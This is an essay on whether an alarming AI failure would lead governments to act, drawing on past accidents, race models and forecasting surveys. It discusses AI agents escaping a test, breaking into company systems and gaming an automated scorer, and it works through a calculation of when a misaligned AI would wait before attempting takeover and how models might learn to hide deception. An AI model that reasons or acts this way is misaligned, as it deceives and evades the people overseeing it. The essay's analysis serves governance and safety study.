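Some writers on AI governance argue that a warning shot is likely to produce an international agreement only if five conditions are met. An institution must already exist that can bring rivals together and draft an agreement. The evidence must clearly show what caused the harm. The harm must cross borders, the main governments must see some advantage in agreeing, and a workable solution must be available.

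| Event | Existing institution | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Available solution | Binding agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little demand | Yes, but domestic | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Only after signing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Very little | No | Yes, but expensive | No |
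| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, but weak |

Only Chernobyl met all five conditions. Clear attribution can't be strictly necessary, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol without it, although they had good laboratory evidence that CFCs destroy ozone. Cross-border harm fits the results best, since all three events that caused it led to a binding agreement and the other two events led to none. An institution existed in every case, so these examples can't show what happens without one.

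Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially since some conditions affect others. For example, radiation falling on Sweden and Germany gave their governments a reason to demand a treaty, which helped to align the politics. Historians also judge whether the politics were aligned after they know whether governments agreed, so a successful treaty will nearly always seem to confirm that condition. A fairer test would have a panel score each new crisis on these conditions in its first month, then check the scores against the outcome years later.

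A serious AI failure could easily meet the condition of cross-border harm, because an agent running in one country can attack computers in another. Tracing the source would be harder than it was for Chernobyl, when scientists could tell from the mixture of radioactive particles that they came from a reactor, and from the wind where it was. Governments also have no AI body comparable to the IAEA, which by 1986 had nearly three decades of experience and included both superpowers. Specialists could agree in advance on a definition of a reportable loss of control, as the IAEA's experts did for radioactive releases. American lawmakers have not yet agreed on one.

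### The accidents nobody remembers

All these events are famous, many of them partly because new rules followed. The largest tanker spill in history happened off Tobago in 1979, when the Atlantic Empress collided with another ship. It released nearly eight times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez, but few people remember it, and it led to no law like the Oil Pollution Act. In September 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and forced more than 10,000 people from their homes. The IAEA had been founded two months earlier, but it could not respond because the Soviet government hid the accident for decades.

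AI Impacts describes its list as events that activists used to press for policies that later proved important, though it includes a few exceptions, such as individual episodes of extreme weather. A reader who took the list for a random sample would badly overestimate how often accidents lead to rules. Suppose 10 of 100 accidents lead to new rules. If historians remember nine of those 10 and only five of the other 90, then rules followed nine of the 14 remembered accidents, or 64%, when the true rate was 10%.

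Studying one event at a time can also hide the effect of several together. In 1964 Americans learned that New York doctors had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings but did not pass a law on research with human subjects until 1974, after two more scandals. In one, government researchers had left hundreds of black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. An observer in 1965 would have classified the cancer study as a failed warning.

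### Sputnik

Some alarming events speed up the activity that caused the alarm. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, harmed nobody, so it wasn't a warning shot in the sense used here. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Most Americans were more alarmed, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for science teaching and student loans. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had tripled. The United States also hurried to build more long-range missiles of its own.

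An AI failure can have the same effect because it often shows that a system is dangerous and capable. A safety researcher reading about the July breach would see a reason for tighter controls, while a general might wonder what the same agents could do to an enemy and whether the enemy already had them.

### How a warning could accelerate a race

Fear of a catastrophe might seem bound to slow a race at least a little. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that it need not. In his model, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The model uses five quantities:

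- V is the value of an AGI that works as intended.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- S is the share of V that goes to the country that comes second.
- p is the chance that the AGI stays under control.
- D is the damage each country suffers if it doesn't.

The country that deploys first expects

first = (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I,

and the other expects

second = S × p × V − (1 − p) × D.

The catastrophe hits both countries equally, so the term with D is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first gives

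gain from going first = (1 − 2S) × p × V − I.

As long as S is below one half, a country gains by going first whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × p), however severe the possible damage, because waiting doesn't protect it from a disaster its rival causes. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to strike.

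In this version a warning shot that makes both countries expect a worse catastrophe changes nothing. It can speed up the race if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Let p₁ be the chance a country gives its own AGI of staying under control, and p₂ the chance it gives its rival's. If the loser gets nothing (S = 0), then

gain from going first = p₁ × V − I + D × (p₁ − p₂).

When p₁ is greater than p₂, the last term is positive and grows with D. So a warning shot that raises D speeds up the race if a country believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Both countries can believe this, although at least one must be wrong. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified building powerful AI partly by arguing that leaving it to others is dangerous.

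Suppose V and I are both 100, and a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 70% chance. If it puts the damage from losing control at 100, its gain from going first rather than letting its rival do so is 80 − 100 + 10 = −10, so it waits. After a frightening accident, it raises its estimate of the damage to 300. The gain is now 80 − 100 + 30 = 10, so it deploys. It still expects to lose 80 by going first, but it would expect to lose 90 if its rival went first. Tan calls cases where countries deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region".

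### Questioning the model

An accident is often better evidence of how likely systems are to fail than of how bad the worst failure would be. Tan lets the warning shot change D but not p. If it lowers both countries' chances of keeping control by an amount x and raises the damage by an amount y, going first becomes more attractive only if

y × (p₁ − p₂) > x × V.

In the example, the left side is 200 × 0.1 = 20, so a fall of more than 20 percentage points in both chances would make the country more cautious than before the accident. If the accident didn't change the country's estimate of D, any equal fall in both chances would slow the country down. In this model, a warning shot can therefore help.

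The effect also depends on whose system failed. If we start from the numbers before the accident and the rival's AI fails badly enough to cut p₂ from 70% to 50%, the country's gain from going first rises from −10 to 10, and it deploys even though the expected damage has not changed. If its own AI had failed instead and cut p₁ to 70%, the gain would have fallen to −30. So a limited failure at one company could make that company more careful while convincing its competitors that they need to win.

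The model's most important assumption is that somebody will deploy. In the example, if both countries held back, each would get zero, which is far better than losing 80 or 90. Tan sets this option aside because he models a race already under way, in which neither side expects the other to stop. He also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but so far AI companies have usually matched one another's advances within months. Tan would reply that AGI will be different.

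*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the perceived cost of losing control is low, both race. At higher costs, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. If the cost is higher still, each does better to pause. In some cases only the leader pauses, and the laggard tries to overtake.

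As a rough calculation, suppose a rival has paused, and a state values victory at 1 and its own pause at 0. Racing to certain victory is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × C, where C is the harm from the catastrophe, so the state should pause if C is above about 5.7. Extinction would surely be worse than that, but a government that regards extinction as science fiction may be imagining a much milder catastrophe. A warning shot could change its mind. Roussel and his colleagues argue that the perceived harm is already rising, although Americans' answers about whether AI could endanger humanity barely changed after the July breach. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

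The two models differ largely in whether a country can trust its rival to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) falls between them. When disaster looks likely enough compared with the profits, the competing firms in its model want to stop if and only if the others stop. If they can't observe one another well, each keeps going in the hope that another will stop first. So a warning shot would do more good if inspectors could already check who was still training large models.

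Tan agrees that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the first to deploy post a large bond or share the prize. With V and I at 100, D at 300 and an 80% chance of control on both sides, his formula gives the second country about 27% of the prize, enough to remove the incentive to deploy before the benefits justify the risk to both. A country that expects to win has little reason to agree to that.

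History offers some support for both sides. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communication line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, apparently because they had come so close to war. But they went on testing underground, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than two decades.

### Overreaction after 1979

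Governments can also react too strongly. Critics of nuclear regulation often say that the reaction to Three Mile Island, an accident that hurt nobody, destroyed the American nuclear industry. After 1979, the NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. Coal plants supplied much of the electricity that cancelled reactors would have produced, and their smoke has killed far more people than American nuclear accidents have.

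But the industry was in trouble before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. AI Impacts, citing Hultman and Koomey, notes that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants and that safety rules were already becoming stricter.

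It probably did make things worse for reactors under construction, because builders had to change designs partway through while paying interest on their loans. The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how one of the new rules could stop a plant altogether. The NRC now required a workable evacuation plan before a reactor could run at full power, and in 1983 the county government decided that residents could not evacuate safely. The owner had spent roughly $6 billion by the time it agreed to close the finished plant, which never went into commercial service. Whether the rule was excessive depends on whether the county was right about evacuation.

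France connected about 40 reactors to its grid in the 1980s while improving its control rooms and training in response to Three Mile Island, as NucNet describes. A country could therefore learn from the accident and keep building. France had a single state-owned utility and a government determined to reduce oil imports, so the difference between the two countries had a lot to do with money and politics. The accident seems to have deepened and prolonged an American decline that other causes had started.

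The evidence of overreaction is stronger in Japan, which shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and has restarted only some of them. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices then led people to heat their homes less, and that the cold killed about 1,280 people in large cities by 2014. That is roughly ten times the estimate of 130 cancer deaths from the radiation. A temporary shutdown to check the other reactors was reasonable, because regulators had just learned that their assumptions about tsunamis were wrong, but keeping so many closed for years is harder to defend.

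### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

An accident can also provoke a strong reaction against an unrelated technology. In the mid-1990s, British scientists linked a fatal brain disease to beef from cattle with "mad cow disease", which had spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other animals. Genetic engineering had nothing to do with it, but AI Impacts lists the scandal among the events behind a rise in European opposition to genetically modified food. That opposition led supermarkets to remove the food and governments to block new crops. People had learned that officials could be wrong about food safety, so they distrusted the next unfamiliar food. Their distrust made some sense, but restricting modified food did not make beef safer.

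The Three Mile Island reforms were much better matched to the accident's causes. Operators had misunderstood their instruments, so the NRC changed both the instruments and the training. It could do this because several investigations had identified those causes before it wrote most of the rules.

After the imagined blackout, a legislature in a hurry might require a person to approve every instruction an AI agent sends to a power station. This rule would sound sensible and be easy to explain to voters, but an engineer relying on the same frozen weather feed would probably have approved the agent's instructions. Requiring the control room's checking software to use a separate source of weather data would have been more likely to prevent the blackout, though few people would campaign for it.

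## Whether anyone can count on a warning shot

Unlike a reactor or an oil tanker, an advanced AI agent might try to look safer than it is. For that reason, some researchers expect no useful warning before a catastrophe. If they are right, the record of how governments respond to accidents is little help, because the first AI failure serious enough to alarm everyone would also be impossible to stop.

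### The case for expecting no warning

Suppose an AI agent has goals its developer does not share, and understands that the developer can retrain it or shut it down. A failed attempt to take control would probably end its chances, so it would behave well until it expected to succeed. A less capable agent might try too early, but it would do too little damage to alarm anyone. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that only within a very narrow range of ability would an AI be capable enough to scare people but still fail.

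A simple calculation shows when an agent would do better to wait. If its chance of success is p today and q in a year, waiting is better when

s × q > p,

where s is the chance that the agent will still be running, with the same goals, a year from now. With p at 10% and q at 80%, the agent should wait as long as s is above 12.5%.

For many current models, s may be lower than that because developers retrain and replace them so often. An agent that expected to be retrained or replaced within months would have little to lose from a clumsy attempt now. It might still wait if it expected its successors to share its goals, or thought it could influence their training.

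Uneven abilities also make early failures more likely. A model may be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at judging whether anyone will notice, and so start an attack it cannot complete. If progress is slow or stalls, many agents could stay in Kokotajlo's narrow range for years.

One commenter doubted that the range was narrow, since far more people could frighten everyone who heard about them than could take over a country. The commenter expected AI systems to embezzle money, threaten their users and cover up their failures long before one could seize power, and put the chance that every frightening event would be a failed takeover at only 10–20%. Kokotajlo agreed that a series of smaller failures might gradually persuade most sceptics.

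### Why warnings may become rarer

In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also expected early failures in fairly weak systems, where people could correct them. But he gave reasons to expect fewer failures as systems improve, even if developers never fix the underlying cause. A more capable system can better predict which behaviour people will detect. And if developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch.

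If reported incidents fell by 90% over the next three years, developers would probably credit their safety training. But reports would show the same decline if agents had learned to hide what they were doing. If both explanations predict the decline equally well, it doesn't favor either one, and developers would need another test, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception.

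Carlsmith expected frightening incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and thought these might well be enough to prevent catastrophe. But he warned that some companies would carry on regardless, because they thought the risk was small or wanted the profit. He compared the problem to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have discussed climate change at the highest levels since the late 1960s without solving it.

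### What the 2026 break-ins settle

The attack on Hugging Face in July contradicts the strongest version of the argument that no warning will come. AI agents got out of a test and broke into the company's systems, and people found out in time to stop them. The attack did little damage but alarmed legislators, researchers and at least some of the industry.

The attack provides much less evidence about whether a more capable agent would wait. In the cases that outside reviewers examined, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, and they were careless enough to set off an alert on OpenAI's network. Investigators can study only the agents that get caught, and those are probably the clumsier ones.

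The reaction doesn't settle the matter either. Americans' answers to broad questions about AI's dangers barely changed, and by early December Congress had passed none of the bills that responded to the attack. Both facts give some support to people who doubted that a limited failure would produce action, but Congress had had only five months to act.

### How much time a warning leaves

Even a clear warning may come too late. The following example is illustrative, because nobody knows the real numbers. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months, and three doublings separate the first alarming failure from one that nobody could control. Then

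time left = 3 doublings × 4 months = 12 months.

After past disasters, only fairly undemanding responses came that quickly, such as the two Chernobyl treaties. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months, which would be more than four doublings, and it gave shipowners until 2015 to phase out single-hulled tankers.

A disclosure delay of 70 days, the median for publicly reported agent incidents, would leave the public less than ten of the 12 months. If AI systems did more and more of the research that improves them, each doubling of capability might take half as long as the one before. Three doublings would then take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that this kind of feedback would leave much less time to adapt, and recommends writing emergency plans in advance. But if capability doubled only once a year, the same gap would last three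 years, long enough for Congress to pass something like the Oil Pollution Act.

The example treats capability as a single quantity and leaves out the progress that safety research could make during those months. Governments can also act much faster when they already have the power they need, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Not knowing the size of the gap may discourage cooperation. In experiments published in 2014, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of players contribute money to avoid a shared loss. The groups often succeeded when they knew fairly precisely how much was enough, but nearly always failed when the amount was very uncertain, because each player was tempted to let the others pay. A warning shot might therefore help more by showing how close the danger is than how terrible it would be.

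### Eight criteria for a successful warning

A framework published on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2026 lists eight criteria that an event must meet to produce an effective response. It grades several kinds of event as pass, uncertain or fail. The table uses the same three grades for the July breach and two imagined events, the blackout and the drone attack on an allied convoy. It assumes that video of the drone attack becomes public. The grades are judgements, and a reader could reasonably change several.

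| Criterion | July breach | Blackout | Convoy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event could plausibly happen | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Timely: it leaves time for prevention | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Sudden: people experience it as a single moment | Uncertain | Pass | Pass |
| Unexpected: it surprises the people it needs to persuade | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
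| Attribution: people believe AI caused it | Pass | Uncertain | Pass |
| Backlash: it turns people against further AI development | Uncertain | Uncertain | Fail |
| Response availability: a good policy and its supporters are ready | Pass | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Each event has a different weakness. The July breach injured nobody and left nothing to film, and the public learned the details over six weeks. But OpenAI admitted responsibility, and members of Congress had bills ready, although the best-known one might not have covered the attack.

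The blackout would affect five million people within seconds. But a frozen weather feed is a simpler explanation than an AI failure, and people would direct much of their anger at the grid operator. Requiring human approval of every instruction, which voters would find the most obvious policy, probably wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

In the convoy scenario, people would see a machine attack medics, and most viewers would probably believe AI was responsible, which is all the framework requires for attribution. But commanders would ask for the drones back within two weeks, and other armies might want them too. If both governments classified the attack, it would also fail on visceral impact and attribution.

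The framework sets a demanding standard because it asks whether an event would help halt the development of superintelligence. A law that made utilities keep their AI agents' logs would count as a failure by that standard, although it could prevent the next blackout. Not every criterion is strictly necessary, as the Montreal Protocol showed for attribution.

### One event or several

The framework leaves response availability out of its grading, because that depends on preparation more than on the event. If an event has an 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven criteria, independently of the rest, its chance of meeting them all is

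0.8⁷ ≈ 21%.

With five such events, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.21)⁵ ≈ 69%.

This looks fairly encouraging, but it depends heavily on the 80% figure. At 60% for each criterion, the two results are about 3% and 13%. At 90%, they are about 48% and 96%. Modest disagreements about each criterion can therefore lead people to opposite conclusions about whether to rely on warnings.

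The seven criteria are unlikely to be independent. A sudden event also tends to be visceral, which raises the chance that one event will meet all seven. Other criteria conflict with each other. For example, if an event takes everyone by surprise, a suitable law is less likely to have been drafted already.

The five events wouldn't be independent either, since they would involve the same governments and the same industry lobbyists. If public hostility to AI depended entirely on a national mood that didn't change between events, the 69% would fall to about 63%. If all seven criteria depended entirely on conditions that didn't change, the events would all succeed or all fail, so the chance of success with five events would be the same as with one.

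The calculation also leaves out how earlier events can change the effect of later ones. People may get used to break-ins and stop paying attention, or a second failure may discredit the excuses made for the first, as the second 737 MAX crash discredited Boeing's.

### What forecasters would conclude

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked two groups how various events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One group was AI experts who were already worried, and they started at about 17% on average. The other was superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, and they started at 0.25%.

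One question concerned AI systems depriving many people of ordinary rights by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. If that happened, the experts' estimates would rise by an average factor of 1.9 and the superforecasters' by 13.4. Only five experts and eight superforecasters answered, and one superforecaster accounted for much of the question's high rating, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

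Another question is closer to what happened in July 2026. It concerned a costly incident after which developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI behaved deceptively. The superforecasters gave this a 32% chance by 2030 and said it would roughly triple their estimates, so 0.25% would become about 0.75%. The experts' estimates would rise by only about a tenth, presumably because they already expected something like this.

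A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that the experts thought a warning shot would make extinction more likely, since it might also frighten people into preventing extinction. The researchers replied that their sample was tiny and that the experts may not have expected society to respond well to this particular kind of event. In a related study, worried participants said they would lower their estimates of the risk after escalating disasters that killed many people or did great damage.

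The estimated chance of catastrophe can rise after a warning shot even if the warning does a great deal of good. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and that in that case, catastrophe has an 80% chance of happening unless people react. A warning shot has a 60% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 20% chance if it isn't, and people's reaction to it halves the chance of catastrophe. Before any warning shot, the chance of catastrophe is about 11%. After one, the chance that AI is hard to control rises to 43%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 17%. Without the reaction, it would have risen to 34%.

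### Waiting for evidence

People who want to wait for a warning shot before imposing strict rules reasonably argue that rules written before anyone understands a failure may target the wrong thing, and that they impose burdens even if the danger never appears. Amodei took much the same position in January 2026.

Many sceptics would change their minds if AI showed dangerous abilities. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts study and debate AI risk for eight weeks. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations would move them, such as independent testers finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

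But one demonstration wouldn't end the dispute. The researchers calculated that, on average, the answer to one of their best questions for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Waiting also makes sense only if the evidence arrives in time. A government that chooses to wait could at least say in advance what evidence would persuade it and what it would then do, which would make it harder to keep delaying after each accident.

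### Acting before a warning

People who want action now can point to how governments have responded to other disasters. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that governments would handle an AI disaster well, because even COVID-19 had not led them to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. One commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which is discouraging for AI because a great many people want it.

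Others replied that Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, focused on AI companies. Hubinger hoped mainly that a warning would change the behaviour of companies that already took the risk seriously, while Shah thought it could lead companies to adopt specific safety techniques. A company can change its practices in a week, though its competitors may not follow.

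Two commenters gave very different estimates of how much warning shots would achieve. Eli Lifland multiplied four rough probabilities to get 0.66%: 75% that a warning shot happens, 50% that people concerned about AI risk have a good plan for it, 35% that they have enough influence to carry out the plan, and 5% that the plan turns a disastrous future into a good one. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, though, he gave an 80% chance that AI developers would become more cautious and put more resources into safety, and a 70% chance that this would be enough.

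Once a warning shot has happened, the chance that it helps is less than 1% by Lifland's numbers and 56% by Larsen's. The two estimates differ in scope, since Lifland counted only cases that would otherwise have ended in disaster. Larsen also relied on researchers changing their priorities, while Lifland relied on campaigners having influence. Another commenter wanted to bet against Larsen's 80%. These were quick guesses in an online discussion, but they show that people who agree on whether a warning will come can still disagree widely about whether it will help.

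### Educating people first

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that people recognise a warning only if they already know what it would mean. One of them imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided this would minimise costs and suffering. News of the deaths would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family suspected murder. By the time investigators had connected the deaths, many people would have settled on an explanation, and some would be arguing about whether such patients should have been on life support.

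This account of how a warning could fail is convincing. The campaigners' remedy is to explain the danger before the accident, but this partly conflicts with the criterion of unexpectedness, because people who have learned to expect AI failures will be less surprised by one. Campaigners can reduce this problem by explaining which events would be ordinary software faults and which would suggest something worse. They would then also be more credible when they say that a particular accident is not a warning.

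A more optimistic argument holds that politicians don't need a disaster to make them act. Politicians could usually wait for an oil spill or a train crash before acting, because it was unlikely to kill them. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including presidents and their families, so leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. Supporters point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

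But the first governments to grasp it started building the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they failed to agree on terms and began an arms race. Leaders also have to believe the danger is real, and explaining it may not be enough to convince them. In the eight-week study, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These sceptics were unusually firm in their views, so a senator with no settled opinion might be easier to persuade.

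### What to prepare

Preparation is compatible with all these positions. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an eventual international halt to frontier AI development, but argue that even people who oppose a halt should want the ability to carry one out. They call the necessary laws, institutions and technical systems an "off switch". For example, governments would have to know where the specialised chips for training large models are and be able to check that nobody is using them in secret. These systems could take years to build, so starting after a warning shot would use up most of the time the warning had provided.

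Smaller measures could be ready much sooner. An investigating agency needs the legal power to demand a developer's logs, question its staff and run the model involved. Aviation could serve as a model, since its accident investigators don't need an airline's invitation. Developers and operators would also have to preserve the relevant records. A rule against altering a system before copying it would have preserved the agents' first message board, which OpenAI happened to erase when it rebuilt a server in July.

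Legislators could draft emergency laws before an incident, when they can debate the definitions calmly. They would need to decide what counts as a loss of control and whether tests are exempt. An expiry date would force them to reconsider the laws once investigators knew more.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that officials regularly interview employees of AI companies, station auditors inside the companies and staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, worried employees notice the danger but don't know whom to tell. Wasil and colleagues also recommend written plans that take effect under conditions agreed in advance, and regular drills to test the plans.

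A drill could use the July breach. Officials and company staff would receive the evidence in the order it appeared, starting with the notes agents left each other, then the alert of 27 June. At each point they would have to say who had the authority to stop the tests and whom they would call. If the tests were still running when the exercise reached 11 July, the participants would have learned something useful without anyone attacking a real company.

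China already has a general emergency system that could cover AI emergencies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the government classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and its emergency law covers preparation, early warning, response and recovery. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. A general framework can establish in advance which officials are in charge, but it can't provide a method for stopping an AI agent that has copied itself to another country.

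Preparation has its own risks. A government could use emergency powers over AI to silence critics or favour a friendly company, so *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also recommends legal limits on officials' use of AI and ways for citizens to challenge that use. A plan for responding to disasters can also become an excuse for not preventing them.

### False alarms

In 1976, after swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. It stopped the programme when some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Officials had acted on a plausible warning, but the episode damaged trust in vaccination.

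A sensible policy for AI would also produce many false alarms. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $1 billion and ignoring a real warning costs $1 trillion. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the warning is real exceeds one in 1,000. A regulator who paused at odds just above that would be wrong nearly every time, and by the twentieth false alarm companies would probably be ignoring the orders or fighting them in court. The first response should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse, such as preserving records and suspending one kind of test. Larger measures should follow only if the evidence gets stronger.

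Researchers can cause false alarms too. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone has a motive to present ambiguous results as alarming, perhaps without realising it. Critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating signs of misbehaviour in their models. Publishing the instructions a model received and how often it misbehaved would let outsiders judge the results for themselves.

Some people who worry about AI go further and say they hope for a warning shot. They usually mean that a small disaster would be better than a large one, which is true if those are the only two choices. But the small disaster would kill or injure people who had not agreed to it, and the evidence that it would prevent the large one is weak. People who hope for a disaster might also do less to prevent it. For example, an engineer who thought a blackout would do good might be slower to report the fault about to cause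 it.

The aviation industry learns from failures that hurt nobody. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes and near misses. Regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly. Staff at AI companies could use a similar system to report an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Most reports would never make the news, but engineers elsewhere could read them and check whether their own agents were trying the same thing.
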